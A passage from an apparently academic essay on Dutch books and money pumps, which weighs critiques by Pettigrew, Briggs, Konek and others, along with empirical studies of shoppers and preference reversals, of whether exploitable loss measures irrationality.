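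Under Hedden's rule, an agent with credence p in rain and q in no rain will buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for x dollars as long as p(1 − x) is at least qx, so its top price is p/(p + q). Its top price for a $1 ticket on no rain is q/(p + q), so the two prices always add up to $1. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, which lost 20 cents in the standard Dutch book, now pays 50 cents for each ticket and loses nothing. The same is true of an agent with credences of 0.9 and 0.9, which lost 80 cents in the standard Dutch book.

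The rule doesn't protect every incoherent agent. If the agent that gave each of three candidates a 0.5 probability of winning also gave each a 0.5 probability of losing, it would still pay 50 cents for each ticket.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, reports an example of Hedden's in which an incoherent agent avoids a sure loss. There are three possible worlds, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The agent has credence 0.7 in w₁, 0 in "w₂ or w₃", 0.8 in "w₁ or w₂" and 0 in w₃. If it sold $1 tickets at prices equal to its credences, an adversary could buy the tickets on w₁ and "w₂ or w₃", exactly one of which must pay, for 70 cents and collect $1. Under Hedden's rule, however, the agent values the tickets on w₁ and "w₁ or w₂" at the full dollar and the other two at nothing. A coherent person who was certain of w₁ would set the same prices, so no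 combination of these tickets can guarantee a loss.

Pettigrew replies that a Dutch book is only one way to choose badly. Offer the same agent a choice between two options, with these values in the three worlds:

| Option | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Total by the agent's credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Y | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The agent chooses Y, although X is better in every world. X has the same value in w₂ and w₃, so to evaluate X the agent uses its credences in w₁ and "w₂ or w₃", which add up to 0.7. To evaluate Y it uses its credences in "w₁ or w₂" and w₃, which add up to 0.8, so Y gets more weight.

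Pettigrew proves that Hedden's rule always favours an option that is better in every world exactly when the agent's credences are ordinary probabilities multiplied by a single positive number no greater than 1. An agent whose credences were all half of what they should be would therefore choose just like a coherent one. To catch that agent too, Pettigrew returns to the usual ticket prices when the agent has some credence in a claim and none in its opposite. Hedden's rule is implausible in this case. Suppose Dima has credence 0.01 in rain, Esther has credence 0.99, and both have credence 0 in no rain. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, but it is surely reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99.

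But the usual prices aren't always the more intuitive ones. At those prices, someone with credence 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation would pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true. Hedden's rule sets the limit at £50, which seems wiser for someone equally confident of winning and losing. Pettigrew's other suggestion is to permit both ways of choosing and to count credences as irrational if they permit a sure loss, even when they don't require one.

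Pettigrew's reply is a good defence of coherence, but it doesn't show that exploitable loss measures irrationality. The agent lost between 2 and 4 units by choosing Y, and that loss depends on where the scale of value starts. Expected utility theory treats the zero point as arbitrary, like the zero on a Celsius thermometer. If we subtract 76 from every value in the table, X is worth 2, 1 and 1 in the three worlds, while Y is worth −2, −2 and −1. The agent's totals are now 1.4 for X and −1.6 for Y, so it correctly chooses X. This reversal is good evidence that something is wrong with the agent's credences, but it doesn't show how wrong they are.

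### Shoppers with changing tastes

Rabinowicz showed how to money-pump agents with foresight but doubts that this proves cyclic preferences irrational. Such preferences can arise in ordinary ways. In an example by the philosopher George Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The left box has a visibly nicer red than the right one, the middle box a visibly nicer blue than the left one, and the right box a visibly nicer green than the middle one. All other differences between the boxes are too small to see. A person who always prefers the box that looks nicer has cyclic preferences, and it is hard to say which of the three comparisons they should give up.

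Shoppers can also be exploitable simply because they need goods at a particular time. A trader can take $2 from the festive shopper of Lanier and colleagues, who bought more of both goods when their prices had doubled. Buying the same bundles in the opposite order would have saved that $2, but it would have meant buying for the feast before the holiday. If the goods are candles, the shopper could have bought them early and stored them, so the $2 was wasted. If they are fresh flowers, the shopper had to spend the extra $2 to have them on the right day. The receipts, and therefore the exploitable loss, are the same in both cases.

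The constrained pump, which never lets the trader lose money in a round, is $0 for this shopper. One utility function can explain both purchases, because the larger bundle would have cost $4 in the first period, when the shopper spent only $2. But the constrained pump can be positive even for a shopper who isn't irrational. Suppose the inconsistent shopper who bought (1,2) and later (2,1) was buying soup and ice cream, first in July and then in January. Each good costs more in its season, but the shopper buys more of it then. The constrained pump is still $2, the same as for a shopper who really is confused.

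### Expecting to be wrong later

Someone can also be exploitable because they are realistic about their future mistakes. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts, a principle he called Reflection. If you learned only that you will have credence 0.8 in some claim tomorrow, you should have credence 0.8 in it now. Van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker could construct a Dutch book over time against anyone who violates this principle.

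Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, collects cases in which following the rule would be foolish. In one, from the philosopher Patrick Maher, a magician named Persi will report how a fair coin has landed. A listener is 90 per cent sure that Persi will know the result and thinks Persi will otherwise guess. But Persi is so eloquent that the listener will be certain of whatever he says. The listener's current credence in heads, given that Persi says heads, is 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.95. But the listener knows that hearing Persi say heads would raise their credence to 1.

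With these numbers, the listener loses 2.5 cents to van Fraassen's Dutch book whatever Persi says. The adversary buys a $1 ticket on heads from the listener for 95 cents, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if Persi says tails. The adversary also bets the listener 2.5 cents at even odds that Persi will say tails. If he does, the adversary wins 2.5 cents. If he says heads, the adversary loses that bet but sells the ticket back for $1 to the listener, who is now certain of heads. The adversary then makes 5 cents on the ticket and 2.5 cents overall.

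Nothing is wrong with the listener's present opinion of Persi. They could avoid the loss by deciding now to trust him completely, but that would make their judgement worse. The size of the loss doesn't show how irrational they are either. It equals the probability of the later mistake times the size of the mistake. If the listener thought Persi only 60 per cent likely to know the result, the chance of heads given a report of heads would be 0.8, and the sure loss would rise to 10 cents. The listener would be four times as exploitable because of a different opinion of Persi, which might be accurate.

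Briggs wants to distinguish the Dutch books that reveal real incoherence from this one. Briggs proposes checking how the bets an agent actually makes would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have bet differently. The tickets on rain and no rain, at 60 cents each, lose money in every world, but the listener's bets don't. If Persi says tails, the listener makes only the two early bets, which would have earned 97.5 cents in a world where Persi wrongly said heads. Briggs therefore considers the listener self-doubting, not incoherent. Similarly, believing a contradiction is different from believing that one believes a contradiction, because the second belief could easily be true.

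Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the test is too strict. Suppose you are eating spaghetti and suspect that you may later forget it. If you do forget, your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, because you have it one night in ten. You are not incoherent by Briggs's test. Now suppose that tomorrow you will also know your own credence, perhaps because someone will offer you a bet and you will notice how you respond. That knowledge becomes part of your evidence, so the test now excludes worlds in which your credence is different and classifies you as incoherent, though knowing your own credence is hardly a fault. Briggs accepted this result in correspondence, reasoning that a coherent agent must be certain that it will respond properly to new evidence. Mahtani replies with the example of a chess spectator who quickly and correctly works out which player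 can force a win, and who is confident but not certain of having reasoned correctly. It would be harsh to call the spectator incoherent.

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that self-doubters face a sure loss. To guarantee a loss, the adversary has to know whether Persi has convinced the listener. If it wrongly thinks he hasn't, it won't sell the ticket back, and if the coin then lands tails, the listener is 97.5 cents ahead. Rescorla proves that once such mistakes count as possible, people with coherent credences who respond properly to what they take to be their evidence cannot suffer a sure loss, whether or not they trust their future selves, though people who plan to respond in any other way still can.

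Rescorla's argument may well clear the self-doubter of irrationality, but it makes the size of a sure loss look even less informative. An adversary who misread the listener one time in a million would still make almost 2.5 cents on average, but the sure loss would fall from 2.5 cents to zero.

### Two people who disagree

The philosopher David Christensen took a different view of Dutch books spread over time. Briggs reports that he held in 1991 that one person's beliefs on two days need not agree, just as two people's beliefs need not. Two people who disagree can easily be exploited. Suppose that Ann has credence 0.6 in rain and Bob has credence 0.4. An adversary buys a $1 ticket on rain from Bob for 40 cents and sells Ann one for 60 cents. Ann and Bob together lose 20 cents whatever the weather, as much as the agent who has credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain.

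Ann and Bob can both be fully coherent, and they may have seen different forecasts. If they share a bank account, they have a good practical reason to talk before betting, but the loss doesn't show that either of them has made a mistake.

Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers do, because otherwise nobody could plan or draw inferences over time. This is plausible and explains why a bad plan for changing one's mind is a fault while a disagreement between neighbours isn't. But the explanation depends on a view about what a single agent must be able to do. We can't use the amount of money lost to decide whether to treat Ann and Bob as one agent or two.

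### What the symptom reading can defend

The main reply to these cases is that a Dutch book matters because of the inconsistency it reveals, not the monetary loss. On the reading that Skyrms took from Ramsey, it shows that an agent values the same arrangement of bets differently under different descriptions. The agent is inconsistent in this way even if it never bets and no adversary exists.

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) accepts that the loss is only a symptom but argues that Skyrms misidentifies the underlying fault. Skyrms locates the inconsistency in how the agent values bets, which would make incoherent beliefs faulty only because of the preferences that go with them. But a being with beliefs and no preferences would surely still have faulty beliefs if it thought rain more likely than "rain or snow". Having a credence is also not the same as having certain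 betting preferences, because someone can fail to have the preferences that a belief should produce, just as they can fail to have the further beliefs it should produce.

Christensen's own version has three steps. A credence of two thirds in a claim makes odds of two to one on it fair, other things being equal, even for people who have good reasons not to bet. A set of odds is defective if someone could work out how to win for certain against it without knowing anything about the world. If a single set of beliefs makes all of those odds fair, the beliefs are defective too.

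This handles many of the difficult cases. Ann and Bob don't share a single set of beliefs, and neither do the listener's present and future selves. It no longer matters whether an agent would foresee the bets or refuse them. Hedden's agent is a harder case, because Hedden denies that a credence of 0.6 makes a price of 60 cents fair when the agent's other credences are incoherent. Christensen admits that the argument is not conclusive and rests partly on intuitions about which bets a belief supports.

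The symptom reading is a reasonable defence of the claim that a Dutch book reveals a fault. But it shows only that the beliefs are defective, not how defective they are, and it avoids the counterexamples by treating the money as unimportant. Someone who defends exploitability this way needs a further reason to use the amount lost as a measure of the defect. Konek separates the two claims, accepting that a Dutch book is a sure sign of a defect but denying that the size of the loss measures how well an agent's credences serve it in practice.

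The most natural further reason is that inconsistent valuations differ in size, as with the two agents who overvalue the pair of rain tickets, one by 20 cents and the other by 80. Comparing sizes seems right when two agents make the same kind of mistake about the same claims, but it is much less convincing when the mistakes differ. Suppose one person hastily gives rain a credence of 0.50 and no rain 0.53, and would correct them as soon as anyone pointed out that they should add up to 1. Another gives rain 0.30 and "rain and wind" 0.31, and after a long discussion still insists that rain with wind is likelier than rain. With $1 tickets, the hasty person's sure loss is three cents and the stubborn person's is one cent.

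## Losses too small or too brief to matter

The hasty person and the stubborn person would each lose only a few cents. Those amounts are invented, but researchers who have measured how much real people could lose through inconsistency have also found small amounts, and people who do lose money this way usually stop quickly.

### What supermarket shoppers could lose

The best-known figures come from the supermarket records for which Echenique and colleagues designed the money pump index. The records cover the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods, to reduce the effect of stocking up, and searched for cycles of up to four purchases. They found at least one cycle in 396 households. In 395 of these, two purchases were enough to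 form a cycle.

The average index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household with the average food bill of $213 a month. For most households the typical cycle scored below 10 per cent.

Even these figures overstate the problem, because the $12.80 applies only to months that belong to a cycle. Half of the inconsistent households had no more than two inconsistent pairs of purchases, out of 325 possible pairs. A trader with perfect foresight could have taken about $51 over two years from a household with two such pairs covering four different months. That is less than 1 per cent of the more than $5,500 the household would have spent on food in that time.

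Some of the apparent inconsistency may have come from errors in the recorded prices. The records give the shelf price, but shoppers paid a different price in 14 per cent of purchases, mainly because they used coupons. Echenique and colleagues couldn't correct for this because the records don't show which coupons a household could have used but didn't. Instead, they tested whether wrong prices could make a consistent household look inconsistent.

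They assumed that each recorded price was the true price plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 1.1 cents per unit, the same as that of the coupon discounts. They also assumed that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. A trader then cannot profit from a rational household at the true prices, so any apparent profit must come from the errors. The more two baskets differ, the larger the profit that errors can create. If one basket has 100 more units of cereal and 100 fewer units of coffee than the other, errors in the four prices would give the trader's apparent profit a standard deviation of about $2.23. The test would therefore reject rationality only if the measured profit was more than $3.67, which errors alone would produce at most one time in twenty.

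No cycle in the data exceeded its threshold, so Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. But they acknowledge that the test rejects too rarely. It sets the threshold as if the trader would exactly break even at the true prices, but a trader facing a rational household would often lose money at those prices. Errors would have to cancel that loss before they could create an apparent profit, so the threshold is higher than it needs to be, and real inconsistencies can fall below it. Even so, Echenique and colleagues had to cut the assumed standard deviation to a fifth of its original value before about 5 per cent of the measured pumps exceeded their thresholds.

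Changing tastes don't seem to explain the pumps, at least for ice cream. When Echenique and colleagues compared purchases of ice cream with purchases of all other food, the average index was 1.5 per cent between summer and winter but 2.2 per cent between winter and spring. Recording error doesn't fully explain the pumps either, because poorer households and smaller households had more serious violations. Errors that affected everyone's prices alike would not obviously produce that pattern, although coupons might, if poorer households used more of them.

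A small loss is also weak evidence of good choices. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets among the goods at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom. The real households violated it about a hundred times as often. The simulated households rarely violated it because a shopper who always splits the budget in the same proportions is perfectly consistent, and a simulated shopper who buys a little of everything comes close to doing that.

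Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, used the same records but reversed the burden of proof, assuming that a household chose at random unless the data showed otherwise. For each household they kept the prices and budgets fixed, shuffled its mixes of goods among the periods thousands of times, and calculated Afriat's index after each shuffle. A household passed if its real score was better than nearly all of its shuffled ones. Only 10 per cent of households passed at the strict 1 per cent significance level, and 40 per cent at the 10 per cent level, although the average household scored 0.95 out of 1, which sounds very consistent.

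So for most of these households, the records are consistent with both a rational shopper whose prices were misrecorded and a shopper who chose at random. The method can distinguish the two when the data are better. In a laboratory experiment in which each person made 50 choices about dividing money with someone else, it ruled out random choice at the 1 per cent level for 72 per cent of participants.

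### Pumping real people

As far as anyone knows, no trader ever approached those households. But experimenters have run money pumps in the laboratory on people who show preference reversal, which means that their choices between gambles conflict with the prices they put on those gambles. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported this inconsistency in 1971, and a transcript of one of their interviews shows how the pump works.

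A student considers two bets. Bet A offers 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150. Bet B offers 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise loses 100. He chooses B every time, but he values A at 550 points and B at 400. So Lichtenstein sells him A for 550 points, lets him swap it for B, and buys B back for 401. He now owns neither bet and has lost 149 points.

Before the last trade, the student sees that he is losing and asks how many times they are going to do this. Yet he is reluctant to change his answers. To become consistent, he could lower his price for A to 399, which he thinks is less than it's worth, or choose A over B, which he says he would not enjoy. He admits that he may change something, but he'd need a lot more time to think. He would probably stop trading long before he settled the question, which would end the loss but not the inconsistency.

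Preference reversals cost people very little when nobody exploits them. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) reviews a calculation by the economist Glenn Harrison, who put the cost in one experiment at about 0.6 cents per decision. That figure takes into account that each decision had only a small chance of counting. If a decision did count, the cost was about 12 cents, on bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85. Braga objects that the true cost can't be observed and that Harrison probably calculated only the smallest cost that fitted people's answers. In Braga's example the true cost is four times the visible one, but four times Harrison's 12 cents is still less than 50 cents.

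Few experimenters have made people pay for their reversals. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, found four experiments that did:

| Experiment | Effect of running the pump |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985 | Average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but reversals did not become rarer |
| Chu and Chu, 1990 | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two rounds, and from 55 to 1 after three rounds in a group with no limit |
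| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003 | Reversal rate fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and to below 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren, 2007 | Only 2 of 54 people still showed reversals after three rounds |

*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) used the most direct design. Participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of trades that lost them money. They learned to give answers that no one could exploit, and did the same with new pairs of bets. In the 2007 experiment, people learned from hypothetical examples of a money pump, without losing any money.

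In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), participants reversed their preferences about as often as before, but each reversal cost them less, and their total losses fell by more than a third. It isn't obvious whether the number of reversals or the total loss better describes how irrational they were. Someone whose prices for the bets moved closer together may have thought harder about what the bets were worth, or may simply have learned to lose less money.

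Some evidence suggests that a pump can correct a real mistake. In the 2003 experiment, the losses mainly led people to lower their prices for the riskier bet. Braga describes an earlier study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman of what causes reversals. About two thirds of the reversals it could classify came from people pricing the riskier bet too high to fit their own choices, and only a tenth came from cyclic choices. Lowering that price is therefore the natural correction for most people, though the student in the interview resisted it.

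People probably don't learn the same lesson from ordinary life. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) points out that transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks. People protect themselves from these with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, and don't need consistent preferences to do so. In the paper's experiment, people traded repeatedly in a market where nobody ran a money pump. The gap between their buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but their preference reversals did not fade.

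People therefore seem to stay inconsistent when they lose nothing noticeable by it, and to drop their inconsistencies, or at least hide them, when someone takes their money. This would make successful money pumps hard to find even if nearly everyone were exploitable.

### Looking for someone who has paid

Successful money pumps are hard to find. Arkes and colleagues searched for research on money pumps, Dutch books and transitivity and found 107 articles. None showed a person being repeatedly exploited because of a preference cycle among three or more options. The four experiments on preference reversal came from another search, which produced 1,036 articles. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth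 a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but the money was imaginary.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) also found no evidence that men's inconsistent beliefs about prostate cancer screening led to economic loss. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did not.

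Arkes and colleagues add that the lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result. The four experiments can also be read as evidence that incoherence is costly, since the participants lost money until they learned. Of over a thousand articles on preference reversal, only those four tested whether people would lose money. We know very little about what happens when someone tries to exploit incoherent people outside a laboratory, because hardly anyone has looked.

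The finding counts most strongly against the claim that incoherence is irrational because it leads to large losses. If decades of research have found almost nobody who suffered losses from it, most people have little practical reason to worry. The finding counts less against exploitable loss as a measure, because the measure concerns only possible losses, but it shows that an agent's score alone is a poor guide to how much it will actually lose.

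### From a rate to an expected loss

Estimating an agent's actual losses means multiplying the rate by the money exposed and by the chance that someone runs the pump. Suppose an agent exposes $10,000, an adversary could take 6 per cent of it, and there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone will try. The pump would take $600, so the expected loss is $6.

If the adversary can repeat the pump, the agent's total expected loss is its expected loss per round multiplied by the average number of rounds before it stops. An agent that has an even chance of noticing after each round goes through two rounds on average. If it exposes another $10,000 each time, its expected loss is $12.

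The money exposed and the chance of meeting an adversary have nothing to do with how well the agent thinks, yet they can easily affect its expected loss more than the rate does. An agent with a rate of 3 per cent and $10 million exposed has an expected loss of $3,000 at the same 1 per cent chance. Its rate is half the first agent's, but its expected loss is 500 times as large.

In practice, an agent with more to lose would also be more likely to meet an adversary. No trader would study a household's shopping for two years to earn $51, but $300,000 is worth some effort. Small losses can attract an adversary too, if many agents share the same flaw. Someone who worked out how to take $6 from one copy of a computer program could take $6 million from a million copies.

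One could object that even a tiny rate will ruin an agent that never notices. The economist Humphrey mentions a version of this as a common, if controversial, defence of transitivity: an agent that violates it can in principle be pumped into bankruptcy. The arithmetic is right. Here is what remains of $10,000 when an adversary takes a fixed share of the agent's money in every round:

| Share taken per round | Rounds before the agent stops | Money left |
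|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | $9,400 |
| 6% | 12 | $4,759 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $9,990 |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | $273 |

At one round per second, the agent in the last row would lose nearly everything in an hour. It loses money at only a sixtieth of the rate of the agent in the first row, which keeps most of its money because it stops after one round.

But the objection applies only under certain conditions. The adversary must be able to come back, and no rival can be offering the agent better terms. The agent must also keep the same prices and preferences after every loss, and must not notice that it is losing money. People usually do notice, at least when the pump is as simple as the one in the interview, where the student caught on before the first cycle ended. A trading program that posts the same prices all night could meet all these conditions, and so could a language model that starts every conversation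 with no memory of the previous one. For agents like these, a limit on total losses or a regular check of the balance could prevent ruin without making their preferences more consistent.

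## Whether a less exploitable agent decides better

Even if nobody tried to exploit an agent, it would have a reason to become less exploitable if the same change improved its other decisions. Staffel defends a view of this kind, partly in joint work with De Bona. Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that people who will never be fully coherent can still gain from every step towards coherence.

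Konek describes Staffel's strategy as looking for something valuable that coherence gives an agent, and then for a measure of distance from coherence on which agents get more of it as they get closer. Credences are valuable because they represent the world and guide action. Staffel measures how well they represent the world by their accuracy, and how well they guide action by how little an adversary could take from the agent in a Dutch book.

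### Steps that improve accuracy whatever happens

Suppose Joshua has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. An adversary can buy two tickets from him for 20 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. The adversary is sure to gain 60 cents on total stakes of $2, or 0.3 per dollar staked.

However the coin lands, Joshua's credence is 0.8 too low for the side that comes up and 0.2 too high for the other side. His Brier score is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², which is 0.34. If he raises both credences to 0.21, the score improves to 0.334 and the sure loss falls to 0.29 per dollar. Both numbers keep falling until both credences reach 0.5, where the Brier score is 0.25 and the sure loss is zero.

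Geometry explains why the improvement in accuracy is certain. The agent's credences can be represented as a point in space, and each possible world as a point with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. The Brier score is proportional to the squared distance between the agent's point and the actual world. The coherent credences form a convex region with the possible worlds at its corners. At the point in that region nearest the agent, the line back to the agent and the line to any world form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Moving to this nearest point therefore brings the agent closer to every world, including the actual one.

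De Bona and Staffel proved a similar result for a class of proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score. A proper scoring rule penalizes inaccuracy in such a way that an agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true credence. Each rule has its own measure of distance, and the result requires the rule to be convex, a requirement some philosophers dispute.

Exploitable loss depends much less on the direction in which an agent's credences move. If they move halfway towards any coherent credences, the agent's exploitable loss falls by at least half. This is because the coherent credences nearest to the agent's original ones remain coherent when they are also moved halfway towards the same target. Each gap between them and the agent's credences is then half what it was.

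### What Joshua knows about the coin

In Konek's example, which comes from earlier debates about accuracy, Joshua also knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is therefore right, and his only mistake is his credence in tails, which should be 0.8.

Joshua could halve his exploitable loss, to 0.15 per dollar, by moving his credences in heads and tails halfway towards 0.5 and 0.5, towards the true chances, or towards certainty of heads. His credences would add up to 0.7 in each case, but his expected Brier score, given the true chances, would differ. Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 would give him credences of 0.35 and 0.35 and a score of 0.273. Moving towards the true chances would give him 0.2 and 0.5 and a score of 0.205. Moving towards certainty of heads would give him 0.6 and 0.1 and a score of 0.485, which is worse than the 0.34 he started with.

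Staffel proposes the path to the nearest coherent credences only as a default for someone with nothing else to go on, as Konek acknowledges. The objection is to using exploitable loss as a measure of how well credences guide action. To test it, Konek gives Joshua a choice between two options, F and G:

| Option | Value if heads | Value if tails | Expected value using credence 0.2 in heads | Expected value using credence 0.2 in tails |
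|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

If Joshua uses his credence in heads, he gives tails probability 0.8 and chooses G. If he uses his credence in tails, he gives heads probability 0.8 and chooses F. At the true chances, G is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 and F is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, so he chooses the better option only in the first case. If he is equally likely to use either credence, his expected payoff is 4.2.

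G is the better option by Joshua's own standards whenever he gives heads a probability below one third. With credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, he is no longer exploitable, but he makes a worse choice than before. He chooses F whichever credence he uses, and can expect only 3.8. With credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, he would choose G whichever credence he used, and expect 4.6, although an adversary could still take 0.3 cents per dollar staked because those credences add up to 0.994.

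At the true chances, the exploitable credences are expected to do at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on the coin, not just the one Konek picked, and better in many. Every such choice has a threshold like the one third here, and a credence leads to the wrong option only if it lies on the other side of the threshold from the true chance. A credence of 0.2 in heads equals the true chance, so it is never on the wrong side. A credence of 0.794 in tails is on the wrong side only when the threshold is between 0.794 and 0.8, and a credence of 0.5 is on the wrong side then too.

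Two coherent people can also differ greatly in how well they choose. Konek compares a conspiracy theorist with an expert forecaster. Both may be impossible to exploit, but the forecaster's credences will lead to much better decisions.

A defender of exploitable loss could reply that it was only meant to measure incoherence. Joshua would be irrational to adopt 0.5 and 0.5, but his fault would be ignoring what he knows about the coin. This reply is fair, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that a less exploitable agent decides better. The defender can claim at most that an agent decides better if it becomes less exploitable without making its credences worse in other ways.

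### Averaging over possible decisions

Konek replaces exploitable loss with guidance value but keeps the rest of Staffel's strategy. Guidance value measures how well an agent's credences guide its choices on average. In each possible decision, the option the agent would choose may have a worse result than the option that would turn out best. The smaller this shortfall is on average, the higher the guidance value.

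Suppose someone offers Joshua a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. His credence in heads is 0.2, so he buys whenever the price is below 20 cents. If the coin lands heads, he should have bought at any price. He refused at prices above 20 cents, which come up 80 per cent of the time, and missed an average profit of 40 cents when he did, so his average shortfall is 32 cents. If the coin lands tails, he should never have bought. He bought 20 per cent of the time, at an average price of 10 cents, so his average shortfall is 2 cents.

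These shortfalls are half of 0.8² and half of 0.2². So when all prices are equally likely, the average shortfall is half the Brier score. Other weightings of prices produce other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for example, comes from giving much more weight to prices near $0 and $1.

Konek uses this link to show that incoherence does practical harm even without an adversary. For any incoherent credences, some coherent credences have a smaller average shortfall however the world turns out. If prices are equally likely, Joshua's average shortfall over tickets on heads and tails is 17 cents, and moving his credences to 0.5 and 0.5 cuts it to 12.5 cents whichever side comes up. The move helps him on average, even though it hurt him in the choice between F and G.

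However, an agent can no longer count on improving its accuracy and its decisions together if it measures them by different rules. Take credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its opposite. Under the logarithmic score, a small reduction in both is certain to help only if the credence of 0.2 falls by between 0.89 and 2 times as much as the credence of 0.9. Under the spherical score, another standard rule, the range is 0.38 to 0.85 times. So if the spherical score is the right measure of accuracy and the logarithmic score is the right measure of how well credences guide decisions, no small step is certain to improve both. Konek therefore has to assume that the two rules are similar enough, but he does not fully defend this assumption and proves the result only for a single claim and its opposite.

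Guidance value also requires a judgement about which decisions matter. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have coherent credences, that Ana's credence in heads is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.35, and that the true chance of heads is still 0.2. Ben will buy a ticket on heads at either 15 or 30 cents, and Ana will refuse it at both prices. Ana misses an expected gain of 5 cents at the lower price, and Ben takes an expected loss of 10 cents at the higher one. Ana's credences therefore guide her better if the two prices are equally common, but Ben's guide him better if the lower price comes up more than twice as often as the higher one.

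Konek considers weighting each decision by the true chance that the agent will face it, by the agent's own credence that it will, or by how much the agent cares about getting it right. Konek rejects the third option as wishful thinking, because credences that work well in the decisions an agent cares about may be no use in the ones it faces. Under the first two, the weights describe the agent's next decision and change from one occasion to the next. Guidance value therefore depends partly on the agent's surroundings, as the average losses do in the example of the ten cities.

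The measure also covers only choices between two options whose outcomes depend on whether a single claim is true, since incoherent credences don't determine how to value more complicated options. And it depends on which credence the agent uses. Konek adds together the results of using Joshua's credence in heads and his credence in tails, but Joshua makes only one choice. If he always asked himself how likely heads was, his mistake about tails would never affect his bets on the coin.

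### Accuracy given up for certain

Another measure of incoherence is how much accuracy an agent could be certain to gain. Joshua could improve his Brier score from 0.34 to 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, a gain of 0.09. He cannot be sure of a larger gain, because no credences can score below 0.25 on both heads and tails. If the coin were fair, such credences would have an expected score below 0.25, which is impossible.

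The gain of 0.09 is also the squared distance from Joshua's credences to the nearest coherent ones, averaged over the two claims. The same match holds for every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up a penalty for each claim, provided we use the distance measure that corresponds to the rule. So the distance to coherence has a meaning even without a bookmaker, because it is also the guaranteed gain in accuracy that the agent is passing up.

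Here is how three measures treat Joshua's possible credences. The last column uses the true chances and treats all prices as equally likely.

| Credences in heads and tails | Exploitable loss per dollar staked | Accuracy given up for certain | Expected shortfall on a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 17 cents |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 cents |
| 0.2 and 0.794 | 0.003 | 0.000009 | 8 cents |

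The accuracy an agent is certain to give up ranks the credences in the same order as exploitable loss, so it has the same problem. It measures how much an agent could improve without learning anything, not how accurate the agent already is. Comparing agents by it also requires the principle that passing up a larger sure gain is worse. This is plausible, since turning down a sure extra $90 seems more foolish than turning down a sure extra $1, but the person who turned down the $90 may still end up richer.

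A measure of distance can also be unstable over time. Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, because the evidence that happens to turn up can make an agent more or less coherent. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. It has credence 0.25 in "rain and a late train" and 0.25 in "rain and a punctual train", but 0.35 in "no rain and a late train" and 0.35 in "no rain and a punctual train". When it learns the weather, it follows the same rule in either case, dividing its credence in each remaining possibility by its earlier credence in that weather. If it rains, its credences in a late train and a punctual train are both 0.5, which is coherent. If it doesn't rain, they are both 0.7, and its exploitable loss is three times what it was before.

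### Consistent choices that are bad

A similar question arises for measures of inconsistent choice, because the money an adversary could extract from a shopper depends on prices as well as on the shopper's preferences. The economists Houtman and Maks proposed instead counting how many observed choices must be discarded to make the rest consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester object in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* that this count treats every mistake as equally serious.

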